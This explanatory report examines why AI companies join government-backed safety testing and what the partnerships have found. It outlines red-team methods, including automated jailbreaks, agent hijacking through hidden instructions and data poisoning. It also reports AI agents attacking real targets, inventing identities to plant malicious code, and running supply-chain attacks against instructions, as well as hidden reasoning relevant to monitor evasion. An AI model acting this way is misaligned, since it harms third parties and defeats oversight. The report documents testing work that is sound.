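# Why AI companies join government-backed safety research, and what joining commits them to

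## The companies, the government institutes and the forums they share

Since 2023 several governments, led by the United Kingdom and the United States, have set up arrangements in which AI companies and public researchers study the risks of advanced AI together. Companies give government testers early access to their models, send staff to scientific meetings, pay into research funds and sign public statements on safety. Almost all of this is voluntary. A *government-backed forum* is any such arrangement that a government convenes, hosts or funds. The companies of most interest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They do not all take part in the same forums, and a company's obligations depend heavily on which ones it joins.

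### Basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Meta is an example. In *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, Riley (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company's newest model, Muse Wonder Full, led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Anthropic models on a legal benchmark and two long coding tests. It came two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a composite index of capability. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, but it is usually Google that signs pledges.

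*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. For Muse Wonder Full, they include extra safety training after the main training run and classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Safeguards can make a model look much less risky. According to Riley, Meta does not rule out that the model without safeguards reaches its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats, but it rates the model with safeguards "moderate or lower". The rating is Meta's own, and the full safety report had not yet been published on release day.

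Meta took that threshold from its *safety framework*, a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Meta now calls its framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In April 2026 it had tested an earlier model under a document titled Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level for release. Meta has promised that such reports will also cover its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it has not yet fixed. Publication lets outsiders check the reasoning, but Meta still writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

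A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before a model's public release. Companies run such tests themselves, as Meta did with Muse Spark, and some also let outsiders run them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the outside testing of one developer's model. Private groups looked for deception, sabotage and ways around the model's refusals. An American and a British government body tested its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and the British testers also tried to bypass its safeguards. No outside tester had continuous access for longer than three weeks.

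Those two bodies are the *AI safety institutes* that matter most for the five companies. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its current official name. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which concentrates on general-purpose language models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025 to show where capabilities stood and how well safeguards were keeping up. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had no permanent basis in statute and that lawmakers had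 drafted bills to give it one but passed none.

### How the arrangements arose

AI companies made their first pledges in July 2023, before the institutes existed, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That November, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where both governments announced institutes. The British institute grew out of an existing task force. The American one goes back to an executive order from the same year, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

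At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Olson later wrote in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that Bletchley and Seoul had produced specific promises by large AI firms to test their systems with the new institutes. That is a generous reading of the Seoul text, which left outside testing largely to the companies' judgement. In August 2024, the US institute signed firmer agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

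In 2025 the official language moved away from safety. The third summit, held in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit. Olson complained that its closing statement dwelt on economic opportunity. About 60 countries signed the statement, but not the United States, which found it too onerous, or the United Kingdom, which objected that it offered too little practical clarity. Within days the UK had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. The US institute became CAISI in June. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security".

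The institutes' work changed less than might be expected after they were renamed. CAISI, the US institute, went on testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although Axios had reported early in Donald Trump's second term that the institute would probably turn from safety to acceleration. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, including some of unreleased models.

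According to the same announcement, CAISI had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* identified these as earlier partnerships with the three newcomers. Axios' account is more plausible. A spokesperson told its reporters that the 2024 arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

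A month later, the White House added its own process. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before the models go to trusted partners. In August the White House told reporters that it had finished the details but did not say whether it would release them, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026). By 10 September it still had not released them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the companies know terms that the public has not seen.

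### Five kinds of forum

The arrangements that have grown up since 2023 fall into roughly five kinds.

A bilateral agreement between a company and an institute is usually a *research agreement*, a document such as a memorandum of understanding that sets the terms on which the two exchange model access, data, methods or staff time. CAISI's agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and developers often share versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI also has partners that build no frontier models, including the nonprofit OpenMined, which works with it on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, and the General Services Administration, a federal agency (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

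Consortia are much larger and require much less of each member. NIST convened one in February 2024 to help the US institute with guidelines and measurement methods. It had more than 200 founding members, including universities and civil-society groups, and all five companies joined (Google in its own name). Joining a consortium shows an interest in the work but little else, and it doesn't give government testers access to unreleased models.

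Jointly funded research programmes support outside researchers with public and private money. UK AISI runs one such programme, the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control and faithful to human intentions. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. A company can contribute cash or computing power to the project without opening any of its models to inspection.

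The governments with institutes have formed a network to compare methods, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Only governments are members, though companies can be guests or contributors. Other meetings bring governments and companies together as participants. Singapore's government hosted one in April 2025 on priorities for safety research, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended.

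Most press attention goes to summits that issue *safety pledges*, which are public, voluntary promises by companies about how they will develop, test, secure or release their models. Bletchley and Seoul were such summits, and two events in autumn 2026 also produced pledges. On 29 September, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document on internal controls and outside audits. On 9 November, heads of government and company chiefs signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

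The five kinds overlap a little. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, which sounds more like a consortium, and the Paris signatories want to build on the institutes' network. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, fits none of the five well. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it exists to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, so signing it has legal consequences that a summit pledge lacks.

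### Who takes part in what

The table shows the five companies' agreements and pledges up to November 2026. A dagger marks an entry or column not yet confirmed against a primary source.

| Company | CAISI agreement | UK AISI agreement | White House pledges, July 2023† | Seoul commitments, May 2024† | EU Code of Practice, 2025† | White House Accord, 29 Sept 2026 | Paris Call, 9 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
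| OpenAI | Aug 2024; since updated | July 2025, memorandum with the UK government† | Signed | Signed | Signed by Aug 2025 | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Aug 2024; since updated | Feb 2025, memorandum with the UK government† | Signed | Signed | Signed by Aug 2025 | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 5 May 2026 | Dec 2025† | Signed, as Google | Signed, as Google | Signed by Aug 2025, as Google | Signed, as Google | Not listed |
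| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 | May 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed by Aug 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | None by 24 June 2026; later signature unconfirmed† | Unconfirmed† | Signed | Signed | Declined, July 2025 | Signed | Not listed |

The entries without a dagger vary in how well they are sourced. Those for Google DeepMind and Microsoft under NIST's announcement, and those for the Paris Call in the Dutch government's text, have first-hand evidence. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic under CAISI rely on a spokesperson's statement to Axios. The entry for Microsoft's British agreement relies on a line in Fox Business. The White House Accord column relies on a Hindustan Times report, which named the six signatories and listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended but did not sign.

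The published lists of Paris Call signatories differ slightly. The Dutch government named nine countries and nine companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, retells a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office that left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and added the company Sakana AI and four civil-society organisations. Neither list included Google or Meta in the days after 9 November, but the Call remains open to new signatories, so this may change.

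Meta's position is the hardest part of the table to settle. When CAISI announced its new partners in May 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that every major US frontier lab now took part in government testing. It listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. Seven weeks later Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major US developer that had not joined, and that officials had been pressing it by email. Meta had not publicly confirmed those exchanges and did not claim to have signed. Its spokesman Francis Brennan said that the company shared the administration's goal of secure American leadership in AI, as reported in French in Begeek's *Meta isolé face au durcissement du contrôle des IA aux États-Unis* (2026), and that it hoped to sign soon, as quoted in the title of Hale (2026), *'We hope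 to sign the agreement soon'*.

That is good evidence that Meta had no agreement with CAISI on 24 June 2026. There is less evidence for the months since. Meta's staff were due at the White House on 4 August, with colleagues from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to discuss voluntary testing, and Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord in September. Neither event amounts to an agreement with CAISI. The Accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, which need not be a government body, so a company could satisfy it without sending CAISI a model. It is unconfirmed whether Meta signed with CAISI after June or has any agreement with UK AISI.

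An institute can test a company's models without an agreement if the company has published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download and test them. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models without a research agreement. A company's consent adds access before release, and often access to a version without safeguards.

The table shows a different record for each company. All five signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024, but their choices differ from 2025 on. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column. Google signed in Washington in September 2026 but is absent from the Paris lists, while Microsoft did the reverse. Meta has signed three of the five public documents and has no confirmed agreement with either institute. Signing a pledge therefore does not mean that government testers have seen a company's models, nor does a testing agreement mean that the company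 will sign the next pledge.

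## How technical collaboration works and what it has found

Once a company has signed a research agreement, the value of the testing depends on what the company and the institute give each other. In a *technical collaboration*, they exchange model access, data, methods, staff time or money for research, but the company makes no promise about how it will build or release its models. Governments contribute classified knowledge of how hostile states and terrorists might attack, which companies can't easily get elsewhere.

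### What each side supplies

Some testers get only the access a paying customer has, while others can see much of how the system works internally. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and "helpful-only" models, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could also read its internal guidance on biological misuse and the chain of thought of its monitoring models (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could continue after attacks that would have gotten an ordinary user banned.

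Anthropic gave both institutes similarly deep access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists models at every level of protection from none to full, design documents, records of known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model, then adapt it as Anthropic added each layer of defence. This access speeds up the search for weaknesses, but as OpenAI points out, an outsider would struggle to find some of the same attacks. The results therefore don't measure how often criminals would succeed.

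Both companies also put in considerable staff time. OpenAI's engineers met UK AISI's about once a week between May and August 2025, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases. Some of the joint work is research that isn't tied to a product launch. In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, the planting of harmful text in the data a model learns from. They concluded that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier developers run internally.

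Knowledge of threats mostly passes from governments to companies. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, where officials can compare a model's answers with information that they cannot share with companies. Some of that expertise can still reach a product. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, built a classifier that flags conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs it on real traffic and says that it appears to work well, based on early data. The company planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

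### From the offer of access to the published result

Companies choose whether to offer a model for evaluation, and a company can decline even if it cooperated the last time. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although UK AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. Ticong found no explanation for the change. Without UK AISI's tests, outsiders had to rely more on Anthropic's own, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

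The company also decides which version of the model to supply. CAISI often receives less protected versions, which are useful because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. To judge the safeguards, testers also need the protected version.

Evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part in CAISI's testing, since few people at a measurement agency would know what a nuclear or biological weapons programme needs. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The US institute set up the taskforce in November 2024 with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health.

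To test a model's safeguards, a *red team* plays the attacker. It usually tries to find a *jailbreak*, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes how UK AISI's red team does this. When one model refused a request about a lethal mixture, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it got past the refusal. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT.

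In December 2025, Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) announced that the time UK AISI needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way around a model's safety rules in general, had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the ministry called this a roughly 40-fold improvement but added that UK AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested.

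The testers then report to the company, which fixes what it can and sends back a new version. The number of rounds depends on the time available. UK AISI could not finish its planned tests of how well outsiders can monitor GPT-6 Astra on long tasks, and told OpenAI that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Publication is the last step, and it does not always happen. The company usually summarises outside tests in a *system card*, the safety document that it issues with a model. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST did not list them. When an institute publishes its own report, it tends to do so after the launch. UK AISI and its American counterpart published their joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after release, in November 2024, and their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after release. The gap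 for GPT-6 Astra was 25 days. Government testers may therefore know about a problem before launch, but outside experts cannot debate it until customers already have the model.

### ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented repairs concern ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product from July 2025 that operates a browser and other software for its user. CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws.

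At first the flaws looked harmless because other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. CAISI's team then combined them with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. It did not say how many attempts the 50% figure was based on, but even a much lower rate would have been serious for a product that handles people's logged-in accounts.

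UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained parts of its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal attack still existed, but finding one took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

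OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after these changes, so readers have to rely on UK AISI's judgement of how large the improvement was. Government testers also did only part of the testing. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with doctorates in fields relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts on the agent for OpenAI, that 16 of those attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers had time to write fixes before launch. CAISI seems to have found its two flaws too late for them to be fixed before launch, since OpenAI describes the attack on the released system as the later stage of CAISI's work.

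### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's case involves fewer figures but a more fundamental fix. Before and after deployment, CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs that check for jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The testers got past early versions of the safeguards with hidden instructions and with several ways of disguising a harmful request. Anthropic patched the specific holes and improved its detection of disguised text. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would not have stopped related attacks. The institutes also built an automated system that takes a weak attack and improves it step by step, and used it to produce another universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences when it published its account in September 2025.

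Anthropic gave neither the number of vulnerabilities nor the success rate of any attack. Both institutes have backed the general account. NIST (2025) confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work with UK AISI, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited the companies with giving AISI the deep access it needed. But both institutes referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. There is good evidence that the testers found flaws and the companies acted on them, but we know much less about any flaws the companies chose to leave out of their posts.

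### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, focused more on the model's own conduct than on its misuse by criminals. Earlier accidents had partly shaped the method. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, in an earlier cyber test, UK AISI had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they were capable of. Some agents then targeted real people and organisations.

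The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Ticong, and OpenAI reported two by its GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them explicitly how they were allowed to use the internet connection. UK AISI listed this as one possible cause.

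UK AISI based a test of Astra on such cases, using other language models to simulate the internet, the software projects and their developers so that no one could be hurt. Astra had to solve a hard security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The testers watched for a *supply chain attack*, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people's programs rely on. They also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity.

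OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the first results. Astra showed the malicious behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had identified the reply as automated in its reasoning.

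UK AISI published its own report on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rate of completed attacks as 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Neither account explains why Astra's figure is so much higher than the 12% in the system card. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later number may come from a different version of the test. Comparing the three models is more informative than relying on either figure for Astra alone.

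UK AISI tested Astra before release, and OpenAI released the model and its system card together on 3 September. The card's change log lists edits on 9, 22 and 29 September, none of which added UK AISI's findings, so the findings were in the original card. OpenAI therefore knew the main finding, that Astra would sometimes attack targets outside its task, when it released the model.

However, the published card did not compare Astra with earlier models on this test. One of the card's main claims was that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI had evidence for this from its own test, which planted targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of the hardest cases and Astra in none. UK AISI's comparison was evidence against the claim, but it did not become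 public until 28 September. It is not known whether OpenAI had the comparison on release day.

The two results can both be right, because OpenAI's test used two planted services, while UK AISI simulated a much wider world with people to deceive. There is also reason to doubt UK AISI's figures. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is less alarming than one that attacks regardless. But UK AISI thinks Astra could possibly behave this way outside a simulation, and in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. UK AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

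UK AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that UK AISI rated at 30.9 minutes of work, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it warned that the mathematics figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

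Later in 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Astra and its successor. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI had planned to use the range for several months, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

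The result has serious limits. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The findings were still useful beyond OpenAI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and the prime minister received the results before publication.

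### Research without a model on the table

In the other forms of collaboration, companies contribute expertise or money. Members of the NIST consortium sign a cooperative research agreement and send specialists to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and measuring capabilities. Their work can improve shared methods, but the consortium has so many members that it is hard to trace a particular guideline to a particular company.

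UK AISI's Alignment Project funds outside researchers. The institute reported in February 2026 that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million and that the first group of grants would support 60 projects. A single grant can be as large as £1 million. Some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests, which raises a question about independence as part of the wider question of oversight.

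The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which researchers drew up from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore, sorts the field into three kinds of work: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. It has no budget and commits no company to fund or carry out any of this work. It may help rival laboratories and governments see where they want the same knowledge. Safety research is one of the few areas in which Chinese and American scientists still write lists of research priorities together.

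Governments also have to agree on how to test, or a result from one institute will mean little to another. The institutes' International Network works on this. A joint exercise published in July 2025 covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or threaten cybersecurity, and the members met in Seoul in 2026 to continue working on best practice. CAISI and UK AISI cooperate more closely. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

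The five companies' contributions look very uneven side by side. A dagger again marks an entry not yet confirmed against a primary source.

| Company | Access for government testers | Research, money and people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent for CAISI; safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and unreleased versions of Astra for UK AISI | About £5.6 million for the Alignment Project†; researchers at the Singapore meeting† |
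| Anthropic | Successive classifiers, and models from unprotected to fully protected, for both institutes; Mythos 5.1 withheld from UK AISI before release† | Alignment Project backer†; joint study of data poisoning; nuclear classifier; researchers at the Singapore meeting† |
| Google DeepMind | Testing before release, under its CAISI agreement | Research memorandum with UK AISI, December 2025; researchers at the Singapore meeting† |
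| Microsoft | Testing before release, under its CAISI agreement; evaluation of high-risk capabilities and safeguards with UK AISI | Research with UK AISI on how society can withstand AI risks; Alignment Project backer† |
| Meta | None confirmed | Researchers at the Singapore meeting† |

OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders see the most and have published the most about it. For Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the table mostly lists what their agreements allow, though there may be similar unpublished accounts of flaws found and fixed. Meta's row contains little, partly because testers could download many of its models without its help.

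### The opt-in reviews of 2026

In addition to this collaboration, the June executive order on cybersecurity provides for voluntary model reviews. The order followed Anthropic's warning in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, reports that some of the benchmarks in the August framework would stay confidential.

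A CAISI agreement is broader than the order because it sets up a continuing relationship with one company, while the order covers only a short period before trusted partners receive a model. The reviews seem to be open to developers that have no agreement with CAISI. For a company that already has one, the practical difference may be small. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial models, so it is the natural place for the reviews. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't confirm whether CAISI carries them out or whether one test can serve both the agreement and the order.

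According to the Bloomberg report, OpenAI and Anthropic both disliked what they saw as the government's inconsistent approach and hoped that the framework would make reviews more predictable. In June, weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with foreign nationals because it feared that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both models and eventually made changes to meet the government's objections.

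### Repairs and release decisions

That episode is the clearest case in which a government's concern about safeguards changed who could use a frontier model. But it is a poor example of what collaboration achieves, because the department used an order, and the Bloomberg report does not say whether a CAISI test prompted it.

When companies and institutes have worked together voluntarily, the documented effect has been on safeguards. If Anthropic rebuilds a safeguard before launch because of a government tester's attack, the public gets a safer product even if the launch date doesn't change. But no public account of these cases describes a company delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of an institute's findings.

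OpenAI has not said that UK AISI's findings changed its decision to release Astra. It limited early access to the model and added a system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour, but it attributed the design of that system to its experience of using Astra internally. It also rated the model at its highest level of cyber risk based on its own investigation. An internal advisory group and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. They had UK AISI's findings and may have given them weight.

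A company could drop a model after a bad test without outsiders knowing, since it would have little reason to announce the decision. CAISI's count in May 2026 included advanced models that remained unreleased, and NIST did not say whether their developers were still preparing to launch them or had held them back because of the results.

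## Why a company joins

When a company joins a government-backed forum, its engineers spend weeks with government testers, it may hand over unreleased models, and officials learn things they could later use to support a law. Eight incentives might outweigh these drawbacks: expert testing and knowledge of threats, a single contact in government, a better reputation, a lower chance of binding regulation, influence over future standards, assurance that rivals are taking the same precautions, fear of informal pressure from officials, and sincere concern about the risks. Companies discuss some of these incentives openly but have good reason not to mention others, so their statements need checking against their conduct.

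### Expertise, a single contact and reputation

*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which Microsoft published when it signed with CAISI and UK AISI, argues that a company can do many kinds of testing alone but needs governments' help to test for national security risks. The institutes and the agencies they work with have knowledge that Microsoft can't get elsewhere. This is plainly true for nuclear weapons, since no private consultancy could lawfully sell Anthropic what it needed for its nuclear classifier.

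Much of the institutes' work doesn't require secret information, though. CAISI found software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, and companies can hire security firms to look for such flaws. Government testers may be more candid than a firm that hopes for another contract, but a developer that wanted only technical skill could buy most of it. If expertise were the main incentive, the companies with the most capable models should also have joined first. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign early, in August 2024, but Google DeepMind, whose models were not far behind theirs, signed with CAISI about 20 months later.

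A single government contact could save a developer from dealing separately with the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the White House. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary gave CAISI this role. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly want something like it, since both have complained about inconsistent reviews. But the benefit depends on other officials going through CAISI, and in 2026 they often didn't. The White House wrote its own review framework, the Pentagon dealt with Anthropic directly, and the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models.

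Reputation is a reason to join only if customers, investors or recruits notice government testing and reward it. Microsoft calls rigorous testing essential to trust in AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same point at the White House in September 2026, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". Investors may matter most to Anthropic. In its leaked share prospectus, which Basu also described, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that tells investors this has a reason to show them that competent outsiders examine its models.

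There is little direct evidence that a testing agreement wins customers or staff, and it can't set a company apart once its main competitors have one too. Customers can't see most of the test results, so a company improves its reputation more by announcing the agreement than by doing the testing. The desire for a better reputation doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of flaws in their own products, though they may have expected repaired flaws to impress buyers.

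### Pre-emption

*Pre-emption* here means accepting voluntary measures to make binding regulation less likely, later or milder. It can motivate a company only if the company expects a costly law and believes that its own voluntary action will help prevent, delay or soften it. Lawyers also use the word for a federal law overriding state laws, and a company may want both kinds of pre-emption.

OpenAI came close to proposing such a bargain openly. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, it suggested that companies voluntarily share access and knowledge with the federal government in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

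The timing of some agreements is also consistent with companies joining to pre-empt regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but Anthropic had told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so this motive fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. Axios noted that CAISI announced its three new agreements in May 2026 one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Such agreements take more than a day to negotiate, but the companies may have known what officials were considering before journalists did.

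A simple model shows how even a weak hope of avoiding a law can be enough. A company joins if

b + d × L > c

where b is the direct benefit of joining, d is the fall in the probability of a costly law that results from the company's joining, L is what the law would cost the company, and c is the cost of joining.

With invented values of b = 1, d = 0.02, L = 100 and c = 2, the left side is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3. This is more than 2, so the company joins, although the direct benefit alone would not have been enough. The break-even value of d is (2 − 1) / 100 = 0.01, so the company should join if it thinks this makes the law more than one percentage point less likely.

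The same condition also explains why a company might leave joining to its rivals. If they have already satisfied lawmakers, one more signature hardly changes the chance of a law, so d is close to zero and the company can stay out and still benefit from the lighter regulation. The last holdout may be in the opposite position, because lawmakers can point to it as proof that voluntary measures have failed. Meta was in that position in June 2026.

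Joining can also make a law more likely. Government testers gather evidence of danger and learn how to examine models, and a future regulator would need both. In that case d is negative and pre-emption is a reason not to join. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could have either effect. Its text leaves room for lawmakers to adopt its measures later, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But Basu reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, celebrated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which makes it easier for the administration not to regulate.

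### Joining and keeping a promise

A company that signs a promise decides separately, perhaps years later, whether to keep it. Suppose a company has promised to finish certain tests before each release, and the tests run late. Waiting would cost it 20 because a rival would launch first. Releasing early would carry a 50% chance of a penalty of 10, perhaps through lost contracts. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so a company that looks only at the money breaks its promise. It would do so even if the penalty were certain. At a 50% chance, the penalty would have to be more than 40 to make waiting the better choice.

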